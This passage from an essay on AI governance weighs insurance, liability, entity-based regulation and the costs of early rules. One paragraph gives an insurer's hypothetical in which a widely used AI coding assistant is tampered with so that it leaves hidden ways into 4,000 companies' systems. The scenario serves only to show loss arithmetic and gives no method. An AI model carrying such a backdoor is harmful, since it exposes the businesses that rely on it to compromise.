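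The insurer must be able to estimate both probabilities and check that the developer does the monitoring. If the insurer charged $100 million either way, the developer would save nothing by being careful and would no longer be risking its own $2 billion, so it would have less reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard.

Insurance also depends on liability, since a developer that owes its victims nothing has no damages to insure against. The Institute for Law & AI made this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), its comments on California's draft AI policy report. It objected that the draft seemed to expect insurance to work on its own.

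*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm when companies would be too careless without it and the insurer does enough to offset the moral hazard. An insurer can inspect its customers, refuse to cover those without basic safeguards, charge more for dangerous behaviour and pay for safety research.

Trout expects the greatest benefit for catastrophes that mostly hurt people who aren't the company's customers. A company whose product injures its own customers will lose business, but people who never bought the product cannot punish it that way. Frontier developers also have particular reasons to neglect such catastrophes, because they are racing for market share, competitors can copy much of their safety research for free, and young companies tend to be overconfident.

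*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) cites encouraging precedents, including American car insurers, who paid for crash ratings and lobbied for compulsory airbags. After American states made employers liable for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also improved in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the insurers caused.

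Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are much more pessimistic, because insurers have tried for more than two decades to make companies safer from hackers and have mostly failed. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. Hackers also changed their methods. In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a surge of claims from ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment, and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

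Cyber insurers mostly judged a customer's security by sending it a long questionnaire, partly because a thorough inspection might have driven the customer to a competitor. They based most premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. After an attack, some of the lawyers that insurers provided discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the record. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to have similar trouble with chatbots and AI agents, though they think driverless cars will be easier because crashes are visible and common.

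Trout replies that a lack of past losses matters less for AI than it did for nuclear power, because an insurer can cheaply test a live AI system. Cyber insurers have also improved, and now scan customers' defences continuously and agree on some basic safeguards, such as a second proof of identity at login. Even a crude premium that rises with the number of users gives a developer some reason to slow down, although it does not reward the developer for using the extra time to make the model safer.

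Trout argues that insurers can price a catastrophe without much data, and cites their 1970s estimate of one serious nuclear incident in 400 reactor-years. Trout considers this far better than WASH-1400's figure of one in 20,000. But the American record is one melted core in 3,840 reactor-years, so the insurers' estimate was nearly ten times too high, while WASH-1400's was about five times too low. Overestimating a danger is at least unlikely to bankrupt an insurer. The insurers may also have been counting less severe accidents, in which case the two estimates cannot be compared directly.

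Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, but the research came before the job and the company did not pay for it. Rather than leave everything to the market, the proposal would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own jointly. A subsidiary that insures only its parent would not satisfy the requirement, because it would not be independent enough to object to anything.

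*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a more direct role for the state, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. Since 1957, that law has combined private insurance for American nuclear plants with a limit on their owners' liability. This helps guarantee that victims get some money, but the limit also brings back the problem of the developer with $2 billion to lose.

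### What insurers cover in 2026

Until recently, most business insurance covered harm from AI by default because the policies did not mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this "silent AI" cover is ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American liability insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation "arising out of" generative AI. If a shop had this clause in its general liability policy and its chatbot gave an answer that led to a toddler being poisoned, the insurer could refuse to pay.

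More insurers have been asking state regulators for permission to use clauses that exclude AI, but in July nobody knew how many would adopt them (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Some may charge extra for the risk instead, since almost every business now uses AI and a policy that excludes it is hard to sell. The insurer WR Berkley has proposed a clause that would exclude "any actual or alleged use" of AI (*The coverage gap*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

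Insurers especially fear a single fault that harms many customers at once. Gen Re, which insures other insurers, illustrated this in August 2026 with a hypothetical insurer that covers 10,000 companies against cyberattacks. Each company pays $15,000 a year for up to $2 million of cover, so the insurer collects $150 million a year. About 200 companies have an ordinary incident each year, costing $250,000 on average, so the insurer expects to pay out $50 million.

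Suppose that 4,000 of the companies use the same AI coding assistant, and somebody has tampered with it so that it leaves a hidden way into their systems. No insurer has records of such an event, so Gen Re thinks nobody can estimate its probability. But the insurer can calculate the most it would have to pay, which is 4,000 × $2 million, or $8 billion. If its policies limit payment for this kind of event to $100,000 per company, that maximum falls to $400 million.

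This calculation requires no probabilities, but someone must first have thought of shared software as a danger. It also limits only what the insurer pays, so up to $7.6 billion of the loss moves back to the 4,000 companies and anyone they have harmed. A $500 limit on an AI agent's payments, by contrast, reduces the loss itself. Insurers can leave a danger they cannot price to somebody else, which a government responsible for the whole public cannot do.

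The largest developers also have trouble buying enough insurance. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors in October that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Its insurance had also not paid all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, adds that perhaps no single insurer has enough capacity. Companies list even remote dangers in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, but the unpaid part of the settlement was an actual loss.

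Insurance could therefore compensate many victims of ordinary failures, but not yet victims of the catastrophes for which Howell would consider stopping a release. Insurers' retreat from AI may also slow its spread, which she wants to protect. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government policies to help build an insurance market, so even this alternative to regulation may need the government to act first.

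### Harm that nobody can undo

Whether it is prudent to wait and learn depends largely on whether mistakes are reversible. Damages can pay for a toddler's medical treatment, but they cannot bring back the dead, and no court can recall every copy of a model that a developer has put on the internet.

Suppose six months of testing would reliably show whether a model can help criminals rob banks, but the delay would cost the public $100 million in benefits. Letting anyone download a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of harm. Ignoring any benefits from a dangerous model, the test is worth the delay if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%, since 1% of $10 billion is $100 million.

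If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the developer can switch it off when the robberies start, say after $200 million of harm. The chance of danger would then have to be above 50% to justify the delay. A regulator who knew only that the chance was between 2% and 20% could still require the test for the downloadable model and allow the hosted model to be released without it. If a model can help make a biological weapon, switching it off after the first attack might be too late.

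Regulators also face a timing problem, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. This is now called the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was a British royal commission from the early years of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unpaved roads. Acting on that advice would have done little about crashes or air pollution, and by the time there was evidence of those harms, cities had already been built around cars.

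Lawsuits come late. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face break-in, and a judgment could take years. Developers may release several generations of models before a court decides what care OpenAI should have taken with the earlier ones.

### Preparing to regulate

One response to the dilemma is to prepare early and make most of the rules later. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to hire experts, protect whistleblowers, collect information from developers and learn to test models. They also want legislators to let officials update legal definitions, so that a change in technology does not require a new law. They reason that capable institutions take years to build, so governments that start only when the risks and benefits are obvious will probably miss the best time to act.

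They expect taxpayers to bear most of the cost and describe the burden on companies as negligible. That is believable for hiring experts, but their list also includes compulsory tests before release, which could delay a product. They go too far in arguing that almost anything governments do to improve the odds even slightly would be worth the cost. That reasoning could justify nearly any expense, even on measures that crowd out better ones.

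The case for preparing also assumes that governments will eventually need to regulate very powerful AI. An opponent of all preemptive regulation, such as Cochrane, would not accept this, and might fear that a new agency will look for something to regulate. But someone who only thinks it is too early for detailed rules, as Howell does, has good reason to want officials who can tell when waiting is no longer wise.

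*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. The law might cover, for example, any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year. American law already regulates many banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly.

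A threshold based on training compute can miss a capable model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024 that outperformed many leading models at programming but almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's SB 1047. A law would also have to specify which calculations count toward the total, which is unclear when developers restart a failed training run from an earlier point or use one model to write training data for another.

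The proposal's main aim is to help the government and the public find out what the risks are. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open which duties the companies should have, but those duties could cover everything a developer does, including how it protects its secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. Such duties could also have applied to OpenAI's hacking tests. An official would not need a list of possible harms to ask what the company was testing and what had gone wrong.

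A spending threshold also leaves a gap, because a small company could cheaply copy a large one's methods or adapt a powerful model that anyone can download, and officials would have no routine reason to examine the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules for models and uses should keep some role.

Information gathered this way would also make liability and insurance a better alternative to regulation. Schwarcz and Wolff support California's reporting law because it can give insurers and governments figures they lack, and they wish companies had been required to report cyberattacks twenty years earlier. Trout is far more hopeful about insurance but also supports reporting.

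### What early rules cost

Opponents of early rules can reply that delaying a product can also harm people. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year fell by more than half after Congress in 1962 began requiring proof that they worked. Other economists attributed part of the fall to other causes. But a patient who dies because a useful drug arrives late usually has nobody to sue, and the family may never know that the drug could have come sooner. Regulators can therefore overlook the harm they cause as easily as developers can.

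Rules can also outlast the reasons for them. Winter and Bullock worry that governments will lock in badly designed rules if they act too soon. Companies that have paid to comply may defend a bad rule because it keeps out new competitors. Legislators can guard against this by making a law expire after, say, three years unless they renew it, though they may renew it without checking whether it worked.

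Some mistaken rules do more harm than others. A useless duty to report incidents wastes some of companies' time on paperwork, while an unnecessary ban on training larger models may leave people without better medicine for years. A legislature can repeal either rule, but it cannot undo the losses people suffered while the rule was in force.
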